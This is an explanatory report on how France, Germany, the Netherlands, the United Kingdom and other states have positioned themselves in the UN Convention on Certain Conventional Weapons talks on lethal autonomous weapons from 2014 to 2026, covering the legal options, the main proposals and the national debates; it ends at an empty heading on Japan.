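# European and middle-power positions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

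## How the Geneva talks work and what the options were

Lethal autonomous weapons can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014, states have discussed whether these weapons need their own rules. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 128 parties in November 2026. Many states and a coalition of campaign groups want a treaty that bans some or all of these weapons. Russia and the United States have resisted new law. Several European states and middle powers have taken their own positions, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India. They disagree about how much control people must keep over the use of force, and whether a commitment to keep that control should be legally binding.

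### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework of general provisions to which the parties attach protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins must accept at least two of them, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that rules on autonomous weapons would make a sixth protocol. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

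The parties last adopted a new protocol in November 2003. It covers explosive remnants of war, meaning shells and bombs that failed to explode or that armies left behind, and it requires a party that controls territory after the fighting to mark and clear the remnants there. The parties had set up an expert group on the subject in 2001 and given it a mandate to negotiate in December 2002. The protocol took effect in 2006, six months after the twentieth state had accepted it. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons hope to repeat this sequence of discussion, negotiating mandate, adoption and national acceptance.

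The parties decide by consensus at each diplomatic stage, so any single country can block an agreement by objecting, as ABC News notes in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The rule also applies to small matters. In November 2017, the chair of the annual meeting proposed a revised agenda after consultations about an item on the use of conventional arms in populated areas. The parties did not reach consensus on the revised agenda and returned to the earlier one, according to the *Final report* (2017) of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (the states that have joined the convention).

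A majority has no formal weight under this rule. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August 2026, just over half of the total, which could have been enough to open negotiations in a body that votes. States that want stronger law can also use the veto. In 2011 a proposed protocol on cluster munitions failed because several dozen states thought it too weak. A state that dislikes a protocol can also avoid being bound by it without using the veto, by letting the others adopt the text and then declining to join.

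### What the states are talking about

For example, a crew might launch a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead over an area where they expect enemy air defences. The aircraft circles for some hours, scans for radar signals, compares them with a stored list and dives on a transmitter that matches. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target but not the specific radar, and nobody confirms the attack.

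The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) is the body of CCW states that has formally discussed the subject since 2017. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft of possible rules, gave a working description of such a weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters or if it is used only against objects, but a drone whose pilot picks each target does not count. The group agreed on this wording only provisionally and left room to exclude certain types of system later.

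International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs any such attack, and three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The radar-hunting aircraft shows how autonomy can make these duties harder to meet. It may recognise the radar correctly while refugees are passing beside the target, but the crew judged proportionality hours earlier, when they could only predict where and when it would strike.

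Human control means the judgment and intervention that people must keep so that someone can still meet these duties. Much of the dispute among states is over whether to call it meaningful, sufficient or appropriate. The GGE on LAWS settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in its rolling text. The measures it listed include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system may carry out by itself. People should also be able to deactivate the system in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without them. This kind of control does not require a person to trigger each attack. Turkey said on the record in September 2026, according to a UN transcript, that it did not read the phrase as a demand for constant direct control or as a new legal standard.

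States can exercise some of that control long before a battle. The *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) distinguishes stages from political direction and research through testing, deployment and use to assessment afterwards. One early check is the weapons review. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. India and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind them.

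### The ladder of options

In 2018 the expert group sorted the proposals into four categories without naming countries. These categories and the campaigners' demand for a general ban can be ranked by how much each would require of a state.

The least demanding option is to rely on existing law alone. A government would keep applying humanitarian law and, where it has a duty to, reviewing its new weapons. If its forces used an autonomous weapon unlawfully, the state would be responsible and courts could try individuals for war crimes, as with any other weapon. The state would have no special duty to tell other states how it builds or tests autonomous weapons.

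Shared guidelines, or a manual, would set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and describe good practice. Participating states would be expected to compare their own procedures with the text and adjust them. The rolling text contains much advice of this kind, such as running realistic simulations before deployment, training commanders and operators, and taking steps against biased data and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). A state that ignored the advice would not break any new rule, and other governments could only ask it why, unless its conduct also violated existing law.

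A political declaration is a public commitment by the states that sign it. The version the group considered in 2018, proposed by France and Germany, was to affirm principles such as the necessity of human control and human accountability, with elements of transparency and technology review. A signatory would have to bring its policy into line and be ready to show that it had done so. If it breached the declaration, it would lose credibility with the other signatories, but they could not take it to court over the breach. It could also withdraw its support at any time.

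A two-tier protocol would turn such commitments into law for the states that accept it. The first tier would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully. In the rolling text, these are systems that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, systems that otherwise cannot be used lawfully, and uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second tier would regulate everything else through limits on targets, time and area like those described above. Many of these limits are worded with "should" in the rolling text, and negotiators would have to decide which to make binding. The scope of the first tier is also undecided. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants it to include weapons designed or used to target people directly, which goes beyond the December 2025 wording.

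A party to such a protocol would have to write the rules into its military orders and procurement, and perhaps into its criminal law. If it broke them, it would violate international law, and other parties could demand that it stop and repair the damage. Enforcement would still be weak, because the CCW has no inspectors. Its parties consult one another and file national reports on compliance, and the Meeting of High Contracting Parties had such reports from 57 of them in 2017.

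A general ban would require its parties to give up all weapons that select and attack targets without human action, including any they already have. A breach would have the same legal consequences as under a two-tier protocol. What a state would have to give up would depend heavily on the definition. Some warships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a wide definition would ban these guns. Supporters could also seek a ban outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could then block the text, but several of the largest military powers never joined those two treaties.

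The options overlap in practice. The same sentence about human control can appear in a manual, a declaration or a protocol, and an agreement can combine binding and non-binding parts. This has allowed diplomats in Geneva to draft the content first and leave the legal form open, using the neutral word "instrument".

### The mandates, 2014 to 2026

- **May 2014.** CCW states held a first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Two more followed, in 2015 and 2016.
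- **December 2016.** The Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India in the chair. (Review Conferences normally take place every five years and can set new mandates.)
- **November 2017.** The group met for the first time. It concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, as Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* records.
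- **November 2019.** The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Ten of them go back to the group's 2018 report: among other things, humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines, states must check new weapons against the law, and they should weigh the risks of hacking and of acquisition by terrorists. The eleventh concerns the interaction between people and machines, which should ensure lawful use. The principles are not binding.
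- **December 2021.** The Sixth Review Conference prolonged the group's work but gave it no mandate to negotiate a treaty.
- **November 2023.** The parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the wording that the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) repeats. The group had until 2026.
- **September 2026.** Under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the group adopted its set of elements by consensus, as a UN (2026) transcript confirms.
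- **November 2026.** The Seventh Review Conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a formula that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, quotes. The experts are to report in 2028, and the parties left open whether the result will be binding.

### Where the main states stood

The table shows where the main states, and four others for comparison, stood on the ladder at the beginning and end of the formal talks. The right-hand column simplifies positions that changed during the autumn of 2026. For France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, it relies on Politico's reporting, based partly on two unnamed EU diplomats, as relayed in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France and Germany had gone further in October, when they joined some fifty states in asking for a mandate to negotiate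 binding rules, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a second-hand account of a report in The Guardian.

| State | 2017–2018 | Late 2026 (summary) |
|---|---|---|
| France | Political declaration | "Hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Political declaration | "International instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
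| Netherlands | Existing law, with shared practice on weapons reviews | Two-tier rules |
| United Kingdom | Existing law | Resisted binding rules |
| Japan | Existing law, with further discussion | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | Existing law, with further discussion | Resisted binding rules |
| India | Existing law; a treaty premature | Existing law; a treaty premature |
| *Austria, Brazil* | Binding treaty | New protocol, negotiated in 2027 |
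| *United States* | Existing law, with shared practice | Optional guidelines |
| *Russia* | Existing law | No mandate to negotiate |

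## France, Germany and the Netherlands: from a political declaration to two-tier rules

### The Franco-German proposal

France and Germany sent the expert group a joint working paper on 7 November 2017, days before its first meeting. The paper proposed only voluntary measures. CCW states would adopt a political declaration, possibly followed by a code of conduct. They would also share more information about how they review new weapons, and a committee of technical experts would track the technology.

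The political declaration was the main part of the Franco-German proposal. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, thought in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the declaration could spell out how states should put its principles into practice. They noted that no draft was yet available in March 2019, so other governments had to judge an outline.

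France and Germany wanted the same declaration for different reasons. In an explanation published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the French government argued that a gradual approach could produce a universal, effective framework acceptable to all. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, presented the declaration as a step towards a binding ban, but Dahlmann and Dickow pointed out that France had not yet shown itself open to binding instruments. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, a 2018 commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), also mentions German motives that had little to do with weapons, namely the wish for a common position with France and a possible worry about limiting German options in AI too early.

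*In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) records the reactions in Geneva. Acheson wrote it for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that favours a treaty. Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland supported a declaration but differed on its content and purpose. Belgium and Spain suggested that it could lead to a draft code of conduct. Latvia and Poland also supported the technical committee and wanted it to report to the expert group. Latvia's support was tentative, since it warned in the same debate against acting before states knew what they were acting on.

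Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted a ban but could accept a declaration as an interim step. Argentina would accept it only as the starting point for a binding instrument, and Chile wanted it to include a commitment to a moratorium. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, insisted that voluntary measures could not substitute for binding law. Panama expected a declaration or a code of conduct to leave gaps, and China opposed both. Russia opposed any concrete result, even an interim one, and the declaration in particular.

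In April 2018 Bulgaria and Luxembourg joined Belgium in backing the Franco-German proposal for a political declaration, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. The proposal lost support outside Europe. That August Brazil and Chile, two of the three countries that had been willing to accept a declaration for the time being, joined Austria in proposing a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. *Crunch Time* (2019), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats this and the Franco-German declaration as the two concrete proposals then under discussion. By the end of the year the United States had come out against any political declaration in the CCW. Russia also insisted on cutting the 2019 talks from ten days to seven, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control*.

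The CCW never adopted the declaration, but the French government described the ten guiding principles of August 2018 as a first result of it. The principles include some of the same points, above all human responsibility for the use of force, but they do not set up a committee of experts or an exchange on weapons reviews.

### A first step or a substitute

Critics feared that a declaration would end the search for a treaty. Frank Sauer, a German researcher who attended the 2018 talks with a campaign group, told ECFR that the proposal was a good first step, but that some countries might join it to make it the last. Dahlmann and Dickow saw the same risk, and added that a declaration would leave many important decisions to national governments even though the consequences were global.

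One argument for the declaration was that reluctant states might sign it when they would not sign a treaty. Rubner (2020), in *Diplomats vs. Robots*, argued that governments accept non-binding commitments more readily because they can depart from them if circumstances change, which matters when they do not want to give up military options early. Such commitments can prepare the way for a treaty, and their content may eventually become customary law. Rubner also doubted that legal form decides whether states comply, since they have broken treaties and often respected non-binding norms. A treaty among willing states would not bind the reluctant ones. The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110 parties by 2020, but the main producers and users had stayed out.

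Rubner's argument is sound as far as it goes, but it did not help the declaration in Geneva. China, Russia and the United States all refused the declaration, so it failed under the same consensus rule that stood in the way of a treaty. The critics' fear that sceptical governments could call a declaration by the whole CCW sufficient remains largely untested. In February 2025, at a summit on AI in Paris, 27 states signed a political declaration on human control. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the minutes of a committee debate, they undertook not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. The treaty talks continued, but a declaration by 27 states does not give sceptical governments the argument that one by the whole CCW would have.

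### The pledge in Germany

The declaration was awkward for the German government because the parties in it had promised more. In 2013 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed to work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that exclude people from the decision to use force. Their 2018 coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and set the aim of outlawing them worldwide. The German verb, *ächten*, can mean to ban legally or to condemn publicly. ECFR translates it as "proscribed" and Rubner as "condemn". A declaration would satisfy only the weaker meaning. The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats repeated the aim in their 2021 agreement. The 2025 agreement between the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, now in force, does not contain it.

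Dahlmann and Dickow criticised the government in 2019 for promising to outlaw something it had not defined. Germany had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the defence ministry's 2016 white paper did not mention military robotics. They wanted the ministry to say what it understood by human control, in a strategy paper that the Bundestag, the German parliament, could then debate. Their model was the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. They also thought a global ban on weapons without human control was a legal and ethical necessity. A machine does not understand what it means to kill a person, they argued, so its use against people violates human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects. Better technology would not remove this objection. (The German foreign ministry was funding an international expert panel on the subject at their institute.)

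By 2020 the German defence ministry had a definition of autonomous weapons, and a researcher told a hearing of the Bundestag's committee on education, research and technology assessment that it was too narrow. A narrow definition lets a government condemn autonomous weapons while keeping or developing most of the systems that others would consider autonomous weapons.

Rubner reports that all the parties agreed at the time that no machine should decide to end a life without human involvement. They disagreed about the legal form. The Greens and the Left wanted a binding ban, negotiated with willing states outside the CCW if necessary. The Bundestag rejected three of their proposals in 2020. In January 2019 it had already rejected a Green amendment on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The Greens wanted the government to press for excluding autonomous weapons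 from EU funding. Two months later, negotiators for the EU institutions still agreed to exclude lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against people.

### France's line between full and partial autonomy

The move to two tiers began with two papers dated 27 September 2021. France submitted one alone and the other together with Germany.

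France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) divides lethal autonomous weapons into two groups. A fully autonomous weapon can act without any human supervision or link to a chain of command, by setting its own objectives or by changing its initial programme or mission without a person's approval. A partially autonomous weapon can identify, classify, intercept and engage targets by itself, but only within a framework that the military command has fixed after assessing the situation. France left remotely piloted, merely automated and non-lethal systems out of both groups.

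Under these definitions, the radar-hunting aircraft described earlier would be partially autonomous, because its crew sets the area and the kind of target. It would be fully autonomous if its software could, without anyone's approval, extend the search to another area or start attacking vehicles instead of radars.

France proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons, since nobody could be sure that such weapons would comply with humanitarian law. Partially autonomous weapons could bring military benefits, including better information about the battlefield and less collateral damage. States would regulate these nationally through legal reviews throughout a weapon's life, testing, training, and a chain of command that remains accountable. Officers would define the rules of engagement and the mission, and people would make the "critical decisions over the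 use of force".

The last requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the same paper allows commanders to assign the weapon the tasks involved in engaging a target. The critical human decision can therefore come when they set the mission, possibly hours before the strike.

Two earlier French documents laid the groundwork for this position. In July 2020 the deputies Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde reported to the National Assembly's defence committee on lethal autonomous weapons. They warned that growing autonomy could remove the human combatant from some critical functions, and stressed that people must keep effective control over them. In April 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), an independent body that advises the armed forces ministry, issued its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*. The committee asked, among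 other things, how the forces could keep their operational superiority without losing their values, and what place people should keep in war. It rejected fully autonomous systems and accepted lethal weapons with some autonomy under strict conditions.

The ministry said it would study the opinion. According to ActuIA, it condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons that could change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the framework initially set. France cited the opinion in the September paper as a basis for its measures.

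In 2017 France had already described autonomous weapons as future technology that has no human supervision once activated, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*. Brazil said that week that it could not support a definition that gave existing technology a blanket waiver. France's 2021 definition still largely exempts existing technology, because few armed forces would want a weapon that rewrites its own mission.

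### The joint papers of 2021 and 2022

The second paper of September 2021, France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies*, adopted the French prohibition and extended it to production and deployment. It revived the committee of technical experts from 2017 as the place for voluntary exchanges about weapons reviews. The two governments also wanted to encourage states outside Additional Protocol I to join the Protocol or voluntarily accept the duty to review new weapons. The outline left the legal form open.

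Five more governments joined them for the July 2022 session, and the joint text appeared that August. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) asked the expert group to seek consensus on a two-tier approach. They reasoned from existing law: a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already prohibited in effect, and a weapon completely outside human control belongs in that class. States should therefore "outlaw" lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They should regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, and the paper sets out what people would have to do at each stage:

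- **Development.** Developers test and certify the weapon's reliability and predictability, and the state reviews its legality.
- **Deployment.** Commanders define the objective and types of target, and set limits on time and area that suit the situation.
- **Use.** People judge distinction, proportionality and precautions, and approve any substantial change to the mission. They can deactivate the weapon unless this is technically not feasible.
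- **Afterwards.** States review the weapon's performance where feasible, investigate credible allegations of violations and prosecute grave breaches as appropriate.

Commanders and operators would also need to understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour before an attack and explain it afterwards. This is probably the most demanding requirement in the text, particularly for software that learns from data. The exception for deactivation could be broad in practice, since a weapon that loses its radio link by design might qualify.

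The prohibition is narrow. Read literally, it covers a weapon only if both human control and a responsible chain of command are completely absent, and a weapon that an officer has ordered into action has at least some chain of command. The preamble recognises more broadly that any lethal autonomous weapon that cannot be used lawfully is in effect prohibited, but the commitment not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use weapons applies only to those completely outside control. The first tier of the 2025 rolling text is broader.

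Basing the prohibition on existing law had a diplomatic advantage, because governments that opposed new rules could read it as a restatement of their existing obligations, while those that wanted a treaty could read it as a draft of the first article. The seven states again did not say whether the result should be binding, and they described their text as a structure rather than a complete package. The text no longer included the committee of technical experts.

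### The Dutch advisory reports

The Netherlands reached this position through two rounds of advice. In 2015 the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) jointly advised the government to make meaningful human control its standard. They said people could exercise this control in a "wider loop" of decisions, by choosing the target, the weapon and the circumstances of its use, without having to confirm each attack. The two bodies thought a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons unworkable and advised against it. The cabinet accepted both points in 2016.

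Dutch diplomats followed this line at the first meeting of the expert group. With Switzerland, they submitted a paper on weapons reviews, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017). Acheson noted that they supported a political declaration, wanted the group to discuss meaningful human control, and would have liked its conclusions to mention concrete steps. They also proposed wording that would have obliged states to take adequate steps to prevent deployment from leading to violations of international law. They did not call for new binding law.

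The two councils returned to the subject in December 2021, this time advising the government to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones. The cabinet adopted that aim in 2022, the year the Netherlands joined the seven-state paper. The Dutch view of control had changed little, since it still allowed a weapon to select targets within limits that people had set. But the cabinet, which in 2016 had thought existing rules and careful reviews were enough, now wanted states to agree on new rules.

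### France and binding law, 2024 to 2026

France moved more slowly towards a treaty. In its 2024 papers it allowed for an additional protocol to the CCW, which was more than it had accepted in 2017. France (2024) still argued that completing the process under way in the CCW offered the best chance of an effective framework. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, combined the two approaches that had competed in 2018. It adopted the two tiers and sought an eventual binding convention, with at least a non-binding code of conduct in the meantime.

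On 17 June 2026 the French National Assembly's European affairs committee went further, adopting a resolution in favour of a legally binding treaty and a common European position. Its rapporteur, the Socialist Pierre Pribetich, accepted that armies had good uses for AI. But in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (Pribetich, 2026), he called the French dividing line too formal and easy to get around, arguing that states could build weapons that stay just below the threshold and quickly switch them to a higher degree of autonomy in a war. He compared this, with reservations, to thresholds in the nuclear field. His own test was whether human control was real, which depends on what the operator knows, how much time they have, whether they can interrupt or change the weapon's action, and how predictable the weapon is.

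This criticism is persuasive because autonomy in such weapons depends partly on software. A commander could confirm every strike in peacetime exercises, then turn off the confirmation step under attack without changing the hardware. The French definition would still classify the weapon as partially autonomous as long as it kept to its assigned mission. A test of real control would detect the change more easily but would be harder to write into a treaty. Pribetich conceded that states had not yet defined meaningful human control well enough.

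The foreign affairs committee took up the resolution on 15 July. Speakers from the far left to the National Rally supported it, but they did not all want the same treaty. Aurélien Saintoul of the left-wing La France insoumise argued that the Defence Ethics Committee had weakened its position in a second opinion in early 2025 by accepting that forces could vary the degree of automation according to circumstances. Pribetich thought the new opinion continued the old one. Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, of the centre-right Horizons group, made her support conditional on keeping the distinction between full autonomy and partial autonomy, which she said protects soldiers and makes the forces more effective.

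Vincent Ledoux, from President Macron's party, raised the old problem of universality. He feared that an ambitious treaty would attract only states that were already convinced and leave them at a strategic disadvantage. He placed France in a middle group with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan. Pribetich replied that deputies were not negotiators. He said the resolution would indicate to the government what parliament wanted, and its diplomats could decide how to use it.

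## The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and India: existing law before new law

The United Kingdom and Japan, which Ledoux placed in the same middle group as France, have been slower to accept new law, as have South Korea and India. All four hold that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that states should work out how it applies before they negotiate a treaty. But their reasons differ, and they have not always voted the same way.

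### The case for existing law

Humanitarian law regulates attacks whatever weapon the attacker uses. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the law's basic principles apply to past, present and future weapons. It is already illegal to use a weapon that by its nature strikes indiscriminately or causes unnecessary suffering. Supporters of a treaty accept this too. The ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), calls the existing rules "technology neutral", and according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, nobody disputes that they cover autonomous weapons. On this view, a treaty against unlawful weapons would add little, and diplomats should instead spell out commanders' existing duties.

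A treaty would also need to define the weapons it covers, and a definition fixed too early could soon be out of date. The expert group agreed in 2018 that technical characteristics alone might not identify these weapons, because the technology changes so fast. It also saw autonomy as a spectrum on which a general threshold would be hard to set. With the wrong threshold, a treaty could ban a gun that protects a ship's crew from missiles and fail to cover weapons its drafters had not imagined.

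The third argument is that if the main producers stay out of a treaty, it would restrain only the states that join, some of which may have to fight those producers. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Russia told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in November 2023 that it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

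The argument about membership is stronger than the argument that existing law is enough. States agree that the law applies, but SIPRI notes that its interpretation remains partly unclear or disputed. For example, the law does not specify how many hours may pass between the launch of the radar-hunting aircraft and its strike, so one government might allow two hours and another ten. The ICRC (2026) sees a trend towards looser limits on where armed forces may use autonomous weapons and against what targets. It warns that this trend, combined with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode the limits that humanitarian law already sets, and it therefore wants binding rules. Defenders of existing law can reply that a shared, non-binding interpretation would also reduce differences in how states read the law, and would be easier to update.

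### British definitions, 2017 to 2022

In November 2017 the UK told the expert group that it was too early for a ban because states had not yet defined the weapons. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Acheson (2017) saw a catch-22 in this because the group decides by consensus and Israel thought it too early even to attempt a definition.

The UK regarded a system as autonomous if it could understand a high level of intent and then choose a course of action to bring about the desired result, without depending on much human oversight. The wording followed British military doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published the same year. The radar-hunting aircraft would not meet this high threshold, because it compares signals with a list and does not understand its crew's aims. The UK could therefore promise never to develop lethal systems that could operate without human control, and the promise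 would hardly affect the weapons that worried other states.

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence criticised the UK's definition as out of step with those of most other governments and recommended bringing it into line, but the government did not do so. By the next Lords inquiry, in 2023, the UK had no operational definition.

The Ministry of Defence had meanwhile changed its approach. Its policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published with a defence AI strategy in June 2022, relied on "context-appropriate human involvement" instead of a threshold for machines. The UK Government explained in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that this means qualified people exercise judgment at many points in a system's life, from design and testing to the choice of targets and the investigation of incidents. How much they intervene,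 and when, depends on the situation. A fight at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than an operation in a crowded city.

This standard fits real weapons better than the old one, because even a simple machine can cause great harm if people use it in the wrong place. But it sets no minimum, and the ministry decides what the context requires, so outsiders have little to judge its decision against.

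### The draft articles of 2023

In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted seven *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) to the expert group, and Poland later joined them. The text is the most detailed version of the existing-law position. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force by themselves, and so clearly covers the radar-hunting aircraft. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out that the US Defense Department's 2023 directive uses the same definition.

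The first article prohibits states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, spread terror among them, or carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. It also prohibits designing them for attacks for which their commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop other autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the effects as the principles of distinction and proportionality require.

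The remaining requirements follow the course of a weapon's life:

- **Development.** States should test the weapon rigorously and review its legality. They should consider limits on targets, duration and area, including mechanisms that make the weapon destroy itself or switch itself off.
- **Planning an attack.** Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, and the weapon has to be reliable enough for this. They should consider what they know about civilians in the area for as long as the weapon will operate, and about how well it recognises targets. They must not authorise its use if they expect excessive civilian harm.
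- **Precautions.** Commanders need to assess which precautions are feasible, such as a different time or place, a warning, or monitoring the weapon while it operates.
- **Accountability.** States should train their personnel, give them controls they can readily understand, and investigate incidents that may involve violations.

Under these articles, the crew of the radar-hunting aircraft would have to consider civilians who might come near a matching transmitter at any time during the flight. But the articles set no maximum flight time and do not require that a person be able to recall the aircraft. Commanders who rely on the machine must do so in good faith and with due diligence, and the urgency of the situation can count in judging whether their reliance was lawful. The sponsors also think autonomy can protect civilians. Commanders may even need to consider using an autonomous weapon if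 that would be a feasible precaution.

Critics say that the draft merely restates existing law, and the sponsors almost concede this in the last article, under which the text would "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". It would therefore bind states no more than guidelines do. When the expert group produced its own outline of non-binding prohibitions and limits in May 2023, the ICRC responded in its *Statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2023) that more specific and practical regulations would be needed, an objection that also applies to the draft articles.

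They would still have had some effect. The United States is not bound by Article 36, so other governments could have held it to a commitment to legal reviews in an international text. The list of things a commander should consider is also more concrete than the general duty of proportionality. According to the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the United States and Australia said that such clarification had to come before any responsible negotiation of a treaty, but neither said how states would know when the work was complete.

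### "Proceed with Caution" and the British reply

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December. The committee disagreed with the government about definitions and international law. It wanted ministers to adopt working definitions without further delay, and called for swift agreement on an international instrument to prohibit systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

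At home, the committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, above all when the system selects and attacks targets. It said the government should show Parliament that its weapons reviews worked for systems that keep learning after deployment, and say what changes would trigger a new review. It also wanted the government to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command and control. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution* adds that the committee wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons.

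The government replied in February 2024, largely agreeing on training and accountability and promising to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel. It said that weapons that change materially after an update should be reviewed again, but it set no threshold for such a change. It repeated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons and did not endorse the proposed ban.

The UK government rejected the proposed definitions. It argued that participants in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty against certain systems, and that such a treaty would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. The government also objected that the definitions depend on what a system could do, so a ban based on them might cover a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice. Pribetich later took the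 opposite view in the French parliament, arguing that a system's potential for autonomy should count because states could switch it on in a war.

The refusal is hard to reconcile with earlier British positions. In 2017 the UK had wanted a definition before any talk of a ban. The Lords' definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon also matched, word for word, the one in the draft articles that the UK had sponsored nine months earlier. This definition is much wider than the French category of the same name and includes the radar-hunting aircraft. The sponsors had limited it to a text without legal force, and the government seems to have feared that a definition might lead to a treaty.

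The government's other main argument was that adversaries would use international pressure and legal instruments to constrain legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. This is a serious argument against rules that would require the UK to give up a military advantage. It is weaker against a narrow prohibition of weapons that the UK says it opposes anyway, because the UK would lose little by accepting one. The government would have to show that such a prohibition was likely to widen during the negotiations, and it offered no evidence for this beyond the tendency it saw in the debate.

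On the international instrument, ministers answered that humanitarian law was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". They preferred a document in which the expert group would state authoritatively how that law applies and set out agreed good practice, which is close to the manual on the ladder of options. They also noted that the UK had joined 51 other states in a May 2023 statement that humanitarian law automatically prohibits some autonomous weapons and that people must remain appropriately involved with the others. This is close to the two-tier approach, and the UK accepts much of that approach as a description of existing law but resists turning it into new law.

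Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that some critics thought the government's reply merely confirmed a course it had already chosen. That criticism is fair on definitions and the treaty, but less fair on the ethics panel, because the government agreed to make the panel's work more open.

### Japan

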